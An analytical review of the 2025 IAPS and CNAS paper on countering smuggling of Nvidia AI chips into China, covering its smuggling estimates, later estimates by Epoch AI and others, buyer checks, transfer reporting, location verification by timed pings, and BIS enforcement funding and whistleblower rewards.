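# The 2025 IAPS and CNAS recommendations on countering AI chip smuggling

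## The 2025 paper and its estimate of how many chips are smuggled

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* is a working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist on the smuggling of American AI chips into China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published it on June 11, 2025 in collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald was a researcher. It updates Grunewald and Fist's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, which CNAS published in October 2023.

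AI developers use these chips, mostly Nvidia's, to train models and to run them for users (inference). In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred unlicensed sales to China of chips above certain limits on calculating power and on the speed of the links between chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, describes what followed. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese buyers, with slower links but roughly the calculating power of its A100 and H100. The department banned those too in October 2023. Nvidia could still sell the H20, a much weaker chip with plenty of memory bandwidth, until April 2025. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces these rules, relies largely on exporters to screen their own buyers.

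A chip is usually sold several times before a smuggler gets it. Nvidia sells to companies such as Supermicro and Dell, which build servers, and distributors resell the servers. The buyer is a front company in a third country, generally in East or Southeast Asia, that orders in its own name to hide the real customer. It then reexports the chips to China, often falsely labeled as goods such as tea or toys. One Chinese company obtained about 2,400 H100s this way through a Malaysian shell company, a firm with no real business.

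Grunewald and Fist make six recommendations:

1. Chip companies and distributors should check buyers much more thoroughly and report to BIS on how they do it.
2. BIS should require notice when controlled chips change owner or location abroad.
3. Chip designers should add software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China.
4. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies should investigate smuggling networks together.
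5. Congress should reward whistleblowers and allow qui tam lawsuits, which private people bring on the government's behalf for a share of the penalty.
6. Congress should give BIS the $313 million that the White House requested for fiscal year 2026.

The 2025 paper does not rank its six recommended measures. According to the paper, each would be useful alone, but they would work better together. In 2023 the same authors ranked candidate measures by criteria that included cost to the government and whether Congress would have to provide new funding.

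### Four lines of evidence

Nobody has a count of smuggled chips. Exporters often do not know where their products end up, and Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly keep BIS from investigating inside China. Grunewald and Fist therefore rely on four kinds of indirect evidence.

As a precedent, the paper cites Nikkei Asia's analysis of customs data, which put shipments of US chips from China to Russia at over $570 million in 2022, despite sanctions, up from $51 million the year before. As evidence of a motive, it notes that the best banned chip was about seven times as fast for training as the best one that companies could legally export to China, and that only two of 22 notable AI models developed solely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chinese companies bought A100s, A800s and H800s legally while they could,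 and DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s. A preference for American chips is a reason to smuggle them, but it doesn't show how many people did.

Press investigations give more direct evidence of smuggling. Besides the order for 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, reporters found another worth $103 million. Singapore's authorities arrested three people over $390 million of servers. In 2024, a Chinese start-up founder guessed that China had more than 100,000 H100s.

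The fourth kind of evidence comes from Grunewald and Fist's own search of three Chinese platforms (Baidu Tieba, JD.com and Taobao) for H100 and H200 products. They checked the results by hand, which left 132 listings, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Some sellers on Baidu Tieba mentioned their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server sellers and 400 for card sellers. Applying those averages to every listing gives 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400, or about 98,000 chips, which appears to be the source of the paper's figure of "around 100,000" in stock. The figure is shaky because some listings are probably fakes, two brokers can advertise the same goods, and sellers who volunteer their stock may not be typical. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as a sign that a market exists.

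The paper also cites Singapore, which accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 although Southeast Asia has few AI companies. I would drop this argument because the 18 percent is based on where Nvidia sends its bills. Goods shipped to Singapore made up less than 2 percent of total revenue, according to Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2025.

### How the simulation works

Grunewald and Fist used this material in a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the number of smuggled chips. In this method, a computer draws a value for each uncertain input from a range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible totals. They modelled two smuggling routes.

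| Route | Input | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One: small resellers and shell companies | Vendors selling into China | 38 to 150 |
| | Chips per vendor per month | 17 to 1,000 |
| Two: cloud companies as fronts | Number of fronts | 1 to 10 |
| | Chips each front buys in a year | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| | Share diverted to China | 40 to 99 percent |

The range for the number of sellers is based on a Wall Street Journal report of about 70, of whom the reporters could verify 25. A separate search for the paper found a similar number, and the paper assumes that the true number could be half or double that.

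Route two is based on much less evidence. Grunewald and Fist counted roughly ten cloud providers in each of four Southeast Asian countries and assumed that at most a quarter in any country would smuggle. They capped each front's purchases at 100,000 chips a year because larger orders attract reporters, and assumed that a front would keep some chips to look like a working business.

They then assigned a 75 percent chance that route one was the only major route, a 20 percent chance that both routes operated, and about a 5 percent chance that the whole framework was wrong. The median estimate was around 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

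Route one can be approximated by hand. When a range covers such different magnitudes, the natural midpoint is the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the low and high ends. That gives about 75 vendors, each selling about 130 chips a month, or 1,565 a year. Multiplying the unrounded midpoints gives about 118,000 chips, close to the published median. The same arithmetic for route two gives about 63,000, but that route counts in only one case in five, so the estimate depends mainly on route one.

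Within route one, nearly everything depends on sales per vendor, because the top of that range is almost sixty times the bottom, compared with four times for the number of vendors. But the paper's own tally of news reports put average sales at approximately 200 chips per vendor per year, which is about the lowest value used in the simulation (17 a month, or 204 a year). Using 200 instead of the midpoint reduces the total from 118,000 to about 15,000.

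Grunewald and Fist chose a higher figure because sales per vendor have a long tail and because larger, more professional operations may have escaped notice. Reporters had found single transactions of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and some sellers described monthly orders in the hundreds. Grunewald and Fist concede that the press is more likely to report big orders, so the median vendor probably sells less than the reports suggest.

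I think the reasoning is right in direction but doesn't fully support the paper's midpoint. The total depends on the average sales per vendor, and 200 chips is probably too low an average because a few big dealers can account for most of the volume. But if 70 of the 75 vendors sold 200 chips each in 2024, the other five would have had to sell about 21,000 each to reach 118,000. That is more than four times the largest transaction the paper cites. Each of the five could have made several sales of that size in the year, but there was no public evidence of this at the time, and a total in the tens of thousands would have fit the evidence about as well.

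The paper also states its confidence inconsistently. In one place it says the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips, and in another that a total above 100,000 is "more likely than not". The second phrase fits the model better. ChinaTalk gives the simulation's 90 percent range as about 17,500 to 780,000 chips, and if the distribution is roughly log-normal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the chance of exceeding 100,000 is only about 60 percent. In 2023 the same authors estimated a median of 12,500 chips for 2024, assuming a concerted smuggling effort. New press reports raised that median elevenfold, and it could change substantially again.

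### The share of China's computing power

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips made up 10 percent of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024 (range 1 to 40 percent) and 6 percent of the inference capacity (1 to 30 percent). The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* reported a higher range from Grunewald, between a tenth and a half of training capacity.

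The comparison sets smuggled chips against one million legally exported H20s and Huawei's Ascend processors. It also needs a guess at utilisation, the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that developers get in practice. The assumed rates for training are 40 percent on an H100 or a Huawei 910C and 60 percent on an H20. For inference, they are 12 percent on an H100 or 910C and 80 percent on an H20. The H20 does far better at inference because of its memory bandwidth, so the smuggled share is smaller for inference than for training.

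The medians can be roughly reproduced. By ChinaTalk's figures, an H20 has about 0.15 times the computing power of an H100, and a Huawei 910C about 0.77 times. Weighted for training, 140,000 smuggled H100s come to 56,000 units, the H20s to 90,000, and the Huawei chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could have supplied to between 230,000 and 350,000. Smuggled chips therefore make up 11 to 15 percent of the total, or closer to 10 percent if the Huawei chips made in China are included.

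The Huawei figure looks too high to me. It is based on the assumption that all of the 2 to 3 million dies (the bare pieces of silicon) that TSMC reportedly made went into chips counted towards 2024, which yields 750,000 to 1.125 million 910Cs after packaging losses. ChinaTalk counts about 650,000 910Cs and 600,000 of the weaker 910B from the start of 2024 until its article appeared in spring 2026. If that count is more accurate, smuggled chips made up a larger share of the chips China could use in 2024, for any given number smuggled.

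### Later estimates

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, estimated in *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, so different models can be added together. The median estimate would be about a third of China's total computing power. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, had estimated 452,000.

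These totals are not directly comparable with 140,000, because they cover two years and count newer, faster chips as more than one. Epoch AI's own comparison separates the years and the units:

| Estimate | Year | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
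| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The agreement for 2024 is weaker evidence than it looks because the later estimates draw on the 2025 paper. ChinaTalk used the paper's figure for 2024 and added its own simulation for the following year. Epoch AI averaged two estimates, one of them based on resale inside China. The resale estimate, about 700,000 H100-equivalents, uses the 2025 paper's ranges for the number of vendors in 2024 and for sales per vendor. Any mistake in the sales range would also affect this estimate, so it cannot confirm the original number.

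The other half of Epoch AI's estimate is a real check. It starts from alleged cases of diversion, meaning chips that left their declared buyer or place, and gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents (180,000 to 1.6 million). The listed cases add up to about 282,000. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that: the US indictment of Supermicro employees, and Bloomberg's reporting on chips apparently missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI discounts both because it is uncertain how much reached China, then scales up the total to account for undetected smuggling. Based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, its median guess is that about a quarter of diversion is detected, with a range of 10 to 80 percent that changes the answer eightfold from one end to the other.

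The independent half is good evidence that smuggling had become very large by 2025, but much weaker evidence about 2024, the year that Grunewald and Fist were estimating. The only shipments that the Supermicro indictment explicitly places in China date from April and May 2025, and the missing Megaspeed chips seem to be mostly Blackwells, which Nvidia launched in December 2024. The independent half does make the long tail of their estimate more believable, because court papers now describe single channels handling tens of thousands of chips, and nobody had documented channels that large when Grunewald and Fist chose their range.

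In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records, as summarised in its *Geopolitics of AI*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. False labels could explain the gap, because the exporter has a reason to lie and the buyer in China, where selling these chips is legal, has little. If the $3.2 billion difference were all AI servers, it would represent about 100,000 chips at the Supermicro case's price of roughly $31,000 per chip.

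That assumption is very uncertain, because two countries' records of the same trade often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a port on the way from somewhere else. The published product codes also group laptops with AI servers, which makes it hard to interpret Tom's Hardware's report that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose 366 percent in the year to March 2025. Some of the missing servers may be the same ones the indictment describes, in which case they should not be counted twice.

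Records of individual shipments are firmer evidence but show much smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that works from trade and corporate records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, together worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS considers its findings almost certainly an undercount, which seems right because it counted only chips named explicitly in the documents. The records confirm the route without relying on anonymous smugglers or on the 2025 paper's assumptions.

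### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia long disputed that its chips were being smuggled. A month before the paper came out, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg News that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (2025) reports his argument that the hardware was too big to smuggle easily, since a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. That is true of Nvidia's largest racks, but much of the trade that reporters had described involved eight-chip servers and single cards. Singapore had also already charged three people over the $390 million of servers.

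Nvidia's position shifted in 2026. On a visit to Taiwan before that year's Computex trade show, Huang called on Supermicro to tighten its export compliance, according to Techstrong IT (2026). In June, Nvidia's regional chief still denied that Latin America played a role in smuggling and said that the company screens out suspicious bulk orders from unfamiliar countries, according to *Nvidia denies Latin America role in China chip smuggling* (Patrick, 2026). At the start of December, Huang acknowledged that Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, reversing earlier denials (Deccan Chronicle, *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials*, 2026). Nvidia and its critics now agree that smuggling happens, but the admission does not help much in choosing between estimates of 15,000 and 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024.

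## Checking buyers and tracking exported chips

The order for 2,400 H100s is a good test of the paper's first three measures because Grunewald and Fist describe it step by step. Their account comes from The Information, which interviewed eight smugglers as well as Nvidia employees and distributors. A company in eastern China placed the $120 million order with a broker in Malaysia. The chips came in servers, about 300 if each held the usual eight chips. The broker helped the buyer set up a Malaysian shell company with a website and an email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre to fool any Nvidia staff who came to inspect. The servers stayed there for some weeks and then went to China.

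In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) found the same combination of shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases since 2025.

### Why sellers know so little

Under the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the chip controls, an exporter commits a crime only by breaking the rules wilfully. BIS can impose civil fines without proving that a company knew of a violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so, and it considers wilfulness and negligence when it sets a penalty. Sellers therefore have a reason to do only the minimum checks, since asking more questions may lose them the sale or reveal something that turns an innocent sale into a knowing violation.

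The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, limit that defence by treating deliberate avoidance of the facts as a form of knowledge. BIS has seldom used this rule, which is a bigger problem than its wording. In December 2024 the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee urged BIS to charge companies with knowing violations when they fail to look into strong signs of diversion.

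Sellers also have a commercial reason to prevent smuggling. Nvidia has called illicit trade a burden on its business, and Grunewald and Fist point out that rampant smuggling could lead BIS to restrict sales to the countries that chips pass through. The Commerce Department has since done something similar. By December 2026, it had said that shipments of advanced chips to five countries would need licences, with an exception tied to US headquarters, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. But such restrictions hurt the whole industry, and one distributor's extra diligence does little to prevent them.

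### What better checks would involve

Some chip companies already go beyond the legal minimum. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip makers' trade group, listed their efforts in 2024:

- software that scans for signs of smuggling
- verification of customers' addresses
- contracts that forbid resale
- questions about how and where the customer will use the chips
- regular audits of distributors' sales
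- anonymous channels for employees to report smuggling

The association did not say which companies do what. Grunewald and Fist think these steps help but won't reduce smuggling much, because most of it probably happens after a distributor has sold the chips. They want thorough checks on every substantial purchase, whoever makes the sale. Nvidia would require the companies that build and distribute its servers to carry out these checks, and could refuse to supply those that didn't comply. Each exporter would also give BIS and the relevant congressional committees a confidential plan for its checks, and BIS would periodically verify that the company was following it, reviewing old customer files if necessary.

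Exporters would bear most of the cost. The paper argues that Nvidia, which had $30 billion of net income in fiscal 2024, could afford it, and that American demand was strong enough for the company to redirect risky sales to US customers.

Most of the checks on the association's list would not have stopped the Malaysian order. The shell company had an address, a website and a data centre because the broker knew that a seller might look for them. A contract against resale would do little to deter a company set up for one purchase. A seller would have done better to ask about things that are expensive to fake, such as how a new company without customers got $120 million and whether it had enough electricity to run the servers. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 300 of them need roughly 3 megawatts before cooling, and a buyer planning only to store them for a few weeks has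 no reason to pay for that.

BIS took a step in this direction in May 2025 with guidance listing warning signs that exporters of advanced chips should resolve before shipping. These include a buyer with no record of such purchases before October 2022 and a data centre that cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips. The guidance creates no new duty to investigate every buyer, but a company that overlooks a published warning sign will find it harder to claim afterwards that it was unaware of a violation.

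### How inspections fail

Checks on buyers also depend on the honesty of the seller's staff. One smuggler told The Information that he got thousands of chips from companies like Dell and Supermicro thanks to "strong personal relationships" with their sales staff. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged Supermicro employees in a case involving about $2.5 billion of servers, some twenty times the value of the Malaysian order. According to the indictment, the conspirators showed inspectors dummy servers bearing labels taken from the real machines.

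The two deceptions call for different checks. In Malaysia, an inspector would have found genuine chips in the right building and filed a correct report, which would have become false when the chips left. Only repeated visits could catch this, and BIS has very few people to make them. In the Supermicro case, if the allegations are true, the genuine servers were already elsewhere and the inspectors checked labels on decoys. An inspector could have detected this by switching on a server and reading the serial numbers electronically.

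### Notice of sales and movements

The second measure would give BIS a record of who holds each chip. It would not need new legislation. Grunewald and Fist drafted it as a new section 743.7 of the EAR, modelled on an existing reporting rule for thermal imaging cameras.

The reporting duty would apply to changes of owner or location that involve a foreign party or place and cover more than 100 items in any three-month period. The items are computers and electronic assemblies that contain restricted chips, which fall under export control number 4A090. The owner before the transfer would have to report it, with the purchase order and a spreadsheet that gives each item's serial number, the new owner, the operator of the new site and the dates. Under the draft, the identifier should be the most tamper-resistant one that can be inspected on the device, which would make it harder to cheat by moving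 labels.

"Location change" is defined broadly to include moves between two buildings of the same company and temporary moves for a demonstration. Loans and leases do not count as changes of ownership, so a cloud company could rent its chips to a Chinese customer without reporting anything, as long as the hardware did not move.

The draft doesn't specify whether an "item" is a single card or a whole server, and both can fall under 4A090. If BIS counted cards, the reporting duty would begin at 101 chips. If it counted eight-chip servers, a company could move 100 of them, or 800 chips, every three months without a report. The Malaysian order, at 2,400 cards or 300 servers, exceeds the limit on either reading.

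On the natural reading of the draft, splitting an order among several shell companies would not avoid the rule, because the duty to report falls on the seller and there is no separate allowance for each buyer. A distributor that sold 100 servers to each of three shell companies in one quarter would have transferred 300 items and would have to report them all. If each buyer had its own allowance, avoiding a report on that order would take three buyers with servers as the unit, or 24 with cards.

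A smuggler would have to split the order among sellers instead. Most of the Chinese dealers whom reporters interviewed bought from several distributors, so buying 100 servers from each of three distributors is realistic, while buying 100 cards from each of 24 would be far more trouble. BIS could close most of this gap with one sentence defining an item as a single accelerator chip, however the seller packages it.

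The reporting deadline is another weakness. The paper's main text says companies would report within a month, but the draft gives them until the last day of the month after the transfer. A distributor that sold the servers on March 1 could wait until April 30. The chips in the Malaysian case sat in the data centre for only "an unspecified number of weeks", so they could have reached China before BIS knew of the sale.

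The final leg, from Malaysia to China, would go unreported, because the shell company would own the chips by then and would be responsible for reporting the move. But BIS would have a list of 2,400 serial numbers (or 300, for servers) with a declared address in Malaysia, and it could ask to see the chips. If one turned up in China, in a seller's photograph or a repair request, BIS could trace it to the last declared buyer and to the distributor that chose that buyer. Even if the shell company disappeared, the distributor would still have a business to protect. BIS could put the distributor on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign companies, and tell Nvidia to stop supplying it.

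### How location verification works

A register records where owners say their chips are. Location verification is meant to test whether that is true, without sending anyone to look.

Grunewald and Fist favour a method that uses the speed of light. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

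Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so the greatest possible distance is 200 km multiplied by half the round-trip time. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. For a landmark server in Singapore, approximate distances give these limits:

| Place | Distance from Singapore | Fastest possible reply |
|---|---|---|
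| Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 3 ms |
| Southern Hainan (China) | 2,000 km | 20 ms |
| Hanoi | 2,200 km | 22 ms |
| Shenzhen (China) | 2,600 km | 26 ms |

A chip in Shenzhen cannot respond in less than about 26 milliseconds, whatever its owner does. Indirect cable routes and network equipment make real responses slower, but delay can only make a chip seem further away. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore considers the method harder to fool than GPS. The method is much less precise than GPS, but IAPS judges it precise enough for export controls.

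The table also shows why one server is not enough. A server in Singapore can easily confirm that a chip in Kuala Lumpur is outside China, but it can't do so for a chip in Hanoi, because no reply from there could arrive within the 20-millisecond limit that rules out Hainan. Hanoi would need its own landmark server, and because the Chinese border is less than 150 km away, that server could accept only replies faster than 1.5 milliseconds. Ordinary network delay might well push a chip that really is in Hanoi over the limit. This difficulty matters because Vietnam is one of the countries through which C4ADS traced shipments to China.

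A fast, correctly signed reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, unless someone has extracted its key and is using it to reply from another machine. A slow or missing reply proves little, because the chip may be in China but may also be switched off, broken, in storage or behind a badly configured firewall. A single missing reply is therefore hardly worth following up, but there is good reason to investigate if several hundred chips that one buyer bought together all stop replying in the same week.

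Grunewald and Fist suggest checking chips within a month of shipping and regularly after that. In the Malaysian case, the chips would probably have passed the first check if the broker had plugged them in, because they were in Malaysia. They would have failed the next check after they left. That would have been too late to stop the shipment, and the chips would still have worked in China, but Nvidia would have learned of the loss from its own records rather than from a newspaper. It could then have refused the broker's next order.

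Location checks also depend on the register. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, discuss the US decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Once some chips of a model can be in China legally, finding one there doesn't prove it was smuggled unless the authorities know where that particular chip should be.

### The CSET study

The most thorough assessment is *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), written by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It compares how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable five kinds of method are: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation, which includes GPS and timed pings.

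Only physical inspections and timed pings met all four criteria. Feldgoise explained in an interview with Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that the other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. The three researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what inspections and pings would each cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of the scenarios.

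The result holds in every scenario, so it is unlikely to be due to one bad assumption. It also makes sense, since another ping costs almost nothing and another inspection requires someone to travel. But the result only compares the two methods, so it doesn't show that BIS should spend additional money on pings rather than on, say, more investigators.

CSET expects a ping system to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs at a "feasible but non-trivial" price, but it finds significant shortcomings that it thinks the debate has neglected. Feldgoise says it is impossible to know how much the added costs would deter smugglers. CSET would let companies choose their own method at first, and have BIS decide after a trial period whether to mandate one. It would keep physical inspections for following up leads. It also wants a single body to track where every chip should be, even after several resales,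 and a BIS-certified third party to run the servers, so that no company with a stake in the results controls the test.

### Is it feasible?

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, publicly opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks. It called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who cosponsors the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November. He said Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing", but when technical safeguards came up their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

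Foster is only one source and has a bill to promote, but other evidence supports him. Independent technical experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available and that much of it was built into Nvidia's chips. Stronger evidence comes from Nvidia itself, which in December 2025 announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers can use to monitor their chips. A small program on the customer's servers collects data on the chips' health, integrity and inventory, and the system combines this data with communication delays to estimate the chips' location. EconoTimes reports that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

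On November 30, 2026, Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States. The purpose was "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion", according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. This requirement makes it hard to argue that rough location checks are infeasible.

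The association's objection that the approach is "untested" is stronger. Fleet Intelligence has shown that it can locate the chips of customers who cooperate, but catching an owner who tampers with the software or feeds it false data is harder. It also covers only 100,000 chips, a tenth of the number of H20s that Nvidia shipped to China in 2024. The requirement would have missed the Malaysian order, because the buyer was a shell company working through a broker, not a cloud provider. It is better suited to the other smuggling route the paper describes, in which a working cloud company serves as the front.

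### Privacy, trust and use from abroad

Some of the resistance is political and commercial rather than technical. In the summer of 2025, Beijing summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips, including American plans for location tracking, Bloomberg reported in *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Nvidia's slogan on the subject is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, CSIS asks whether built-in controls would make foreign buyers in general trust American technology less.

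Supporters reply that a timed ping reveals very little. Grunewald and Fist say the chip's designer would learn roughly where the chip is, and only when the owner chose to prove its location, but nothing about what it is computing. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* adds that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that hampers the chip.

The reply works well for the timing method alone but less well for Fleet Intelligence, which gathers data on the hardware's condition as well as its location. Owners also have less choice once proof of location becomes a condition of buying chips, as the paper proposes. CSET's idea of a third-party operator would help, because a Malaysian cloud company might accept a location check by an independent body more readily than a program that reports to its supplier.

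A harder objection is that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's regional customers or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. A timing check would give the same result in both cases. The criticism is fair if location checks are expected to keep American computing power from Chinese developers altogether, but the 2025 paper proposes them against smuggling, where the hardware itself crosses the border. Stopping remote use requires checks on the cloud company's customers. The Commerce Department's new remote-access rules, which cover Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, are an attempt to address remote use.

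## Finding and punishing violations

Better records and location checks would give BIS more leads, but in 2025 it had few people to turn them into cases. One export control officer, an official who inspects buyers abroad, covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS reportedly had two in-house Mandarin speakers in May 2024. Grunewald and Fist put BIS's 2024 enforcement budget at $55 million, and estimate that smugglers made $140 million from three reported cases.

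### What BIS has to spend

The $55 million figure understates spending on export enforcement because it covers only the part that counts as defence spending in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2025 President's Budget Request* (2024). The same document lists $86 million and 247 positions for all export enforcement.

This also weakens the paper's claim that enforcement funding has fallen in real terms. The defence part fell from $58.5 million in 2023 to $54.7 million in 2024, but the total rose slightly. Congress's audit office, GAO, found that funding for BIS as a whole roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, before adjusting for inflation. Enforcement funding may still have fallen in real terms, but the defence figures aren't enough to establish that.

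The $140 million figure may be too high. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald 2025) puts three reported cases, apparently the same ones, at nearly 10,000 H100s. The paper assumes elsewhere that smugglers charge 30 percent more than the list price of about $30,000, which would give them a gross profit of $90 million. Some deals were more profitable, since the buyer in the Malaysian case paid $50,000 a chip. The three deals therefore earned smugglers between 1 and 1.6 times BIS's enforcement budget, rather than more than double. That is still a lot, because the same budget has to cover Russia, Iran and every other controlled product.

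BIS has grown since then. The later figures below come from testimony to Congress by its head of enforcement (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*) and the head of the bureau (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The 2025 count of overseas officers comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025).

| Fiscal year | Enforcement funding | Positions | Officers overseas |
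|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $86 million | 247 | – |
| 2025 | $87 million | – | 12 |
| 2026 | $122 million | 299 | 25 |
| 2027 (requested) | $301 million | 669 | 65 |

CyberScoop's opinion piece *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026) gives the $122 million as 2025 spending, but Kessler's testimony assigns it to fiscal 2026.

Caseloads explain the requests better than the totals do. In mid-2025, BIS field agents handled an average of 23 cases each, while agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations handled six to ten.

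### Help from the intelligence agencies

US intelligence agencies have long tracked smugglers and weapons programmes, and they can collect information inside China, where BIS reportedly cannot investigate. Grunewald and Fist want them to map the smuggling networks and their payments, estimate how many chips pass through each country, and warn BIS when a shipment is about to leave. The agencies would also look into past cases to support prosecutions.

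BIS already has a channel to these agencies, its Information Triage Unit, but the unit mainly gathers information for officials who review licence applications, and smugglers don't apply for licences. When the paper came out, honest buyers rarely applied for licences for the best chips either, because the ban covered all of China.

The paper proposes two changes, neither of which needs new legislation. The Director of National Intelligence would make export enforcement a top priority in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which guides how intelligence agencies use their resources. The Director and the Commerce Secretary would also create a joint team of BIS enforcement staff and intelligence analysts, perhaps within the existing Export Control Enforcement Center. The higher priority would let the agencies spend more on export enforcement, and the team would tell them what BIS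 needs and pass their findings to investigators.

In the Malaysian case, a large payment from eastern China to a new company in Malaysia would have been a good lead. If BIS had received an alert while the servers were still in Malaysia, it could have asked the authorities there to hold them.

An alert is useful only if someone can act on it, and BIS had one officer for the whole region. Secret information is also hard to use in court. If prosecutors can't reveal how an agency learned of a payment, agents must prove it separately with bank records or witnesses. Analysts assigned to chip smuggling cases also have to stop working on something else, and the paper doesn't estimate the effect on that other work.

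### Rewards for informants

A salesperson or data-centre technician may know about a diversion long before any agency does. BIS can already pay informants, but Grunewald and Fist consider the rewards too weak. The Treasury has a reward scheme for reports of sanctions violations, but export-control cases "do not fit cleanly" within it, according to whistleblower.law. The site belongs to a law firm that represents whistleblowers and so has an interest in a new programme.

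The paper backs the approach of the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), a bill by Mike Rounds and Mark Warner that the full Senate passed in 2026. Together, the bill and the paper's advice on it would work like this:

1. A person with evidence of a violation reports it to BIS. Foreigners can do so too, and anyone with a lawyer can stay anonymous.
2. BIS keeps the person's identity confidential, and the law forbids US employers to retaliate.
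3. BIS reviews the report quickly and investigates if it looks sound.
4. If the case leads to a penalty of more than $1 million, the informant receives 10 to 30 percent of it.
5. The award comes from a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund, which also pays for reviewing reports and running the programme. Fines supply the money for the fund.

The programme would cover all export violations, not only those involving chips. The $1 million minimum is meant to keep BIS from being overwhelmed by trivial reports, and it would exclude few serious chip cases. BIS can fine a violator twice the value of a sale, so an illegal sale of 17 H100s, worth about $510,000, could lead to a fine of more than $1 million.

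The awards could be large. In 2023 BIS fined Seagate $300 million for selling hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei. An informant in a case of that size would receive between $30 million and $90 million.

The proposal is modelled on the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets. In one SEC case, the brokerage Merrill Lynch paid $415 million for misusing customers' money, and three whistleblowers shared $83 million, or 20 percent of that amount.

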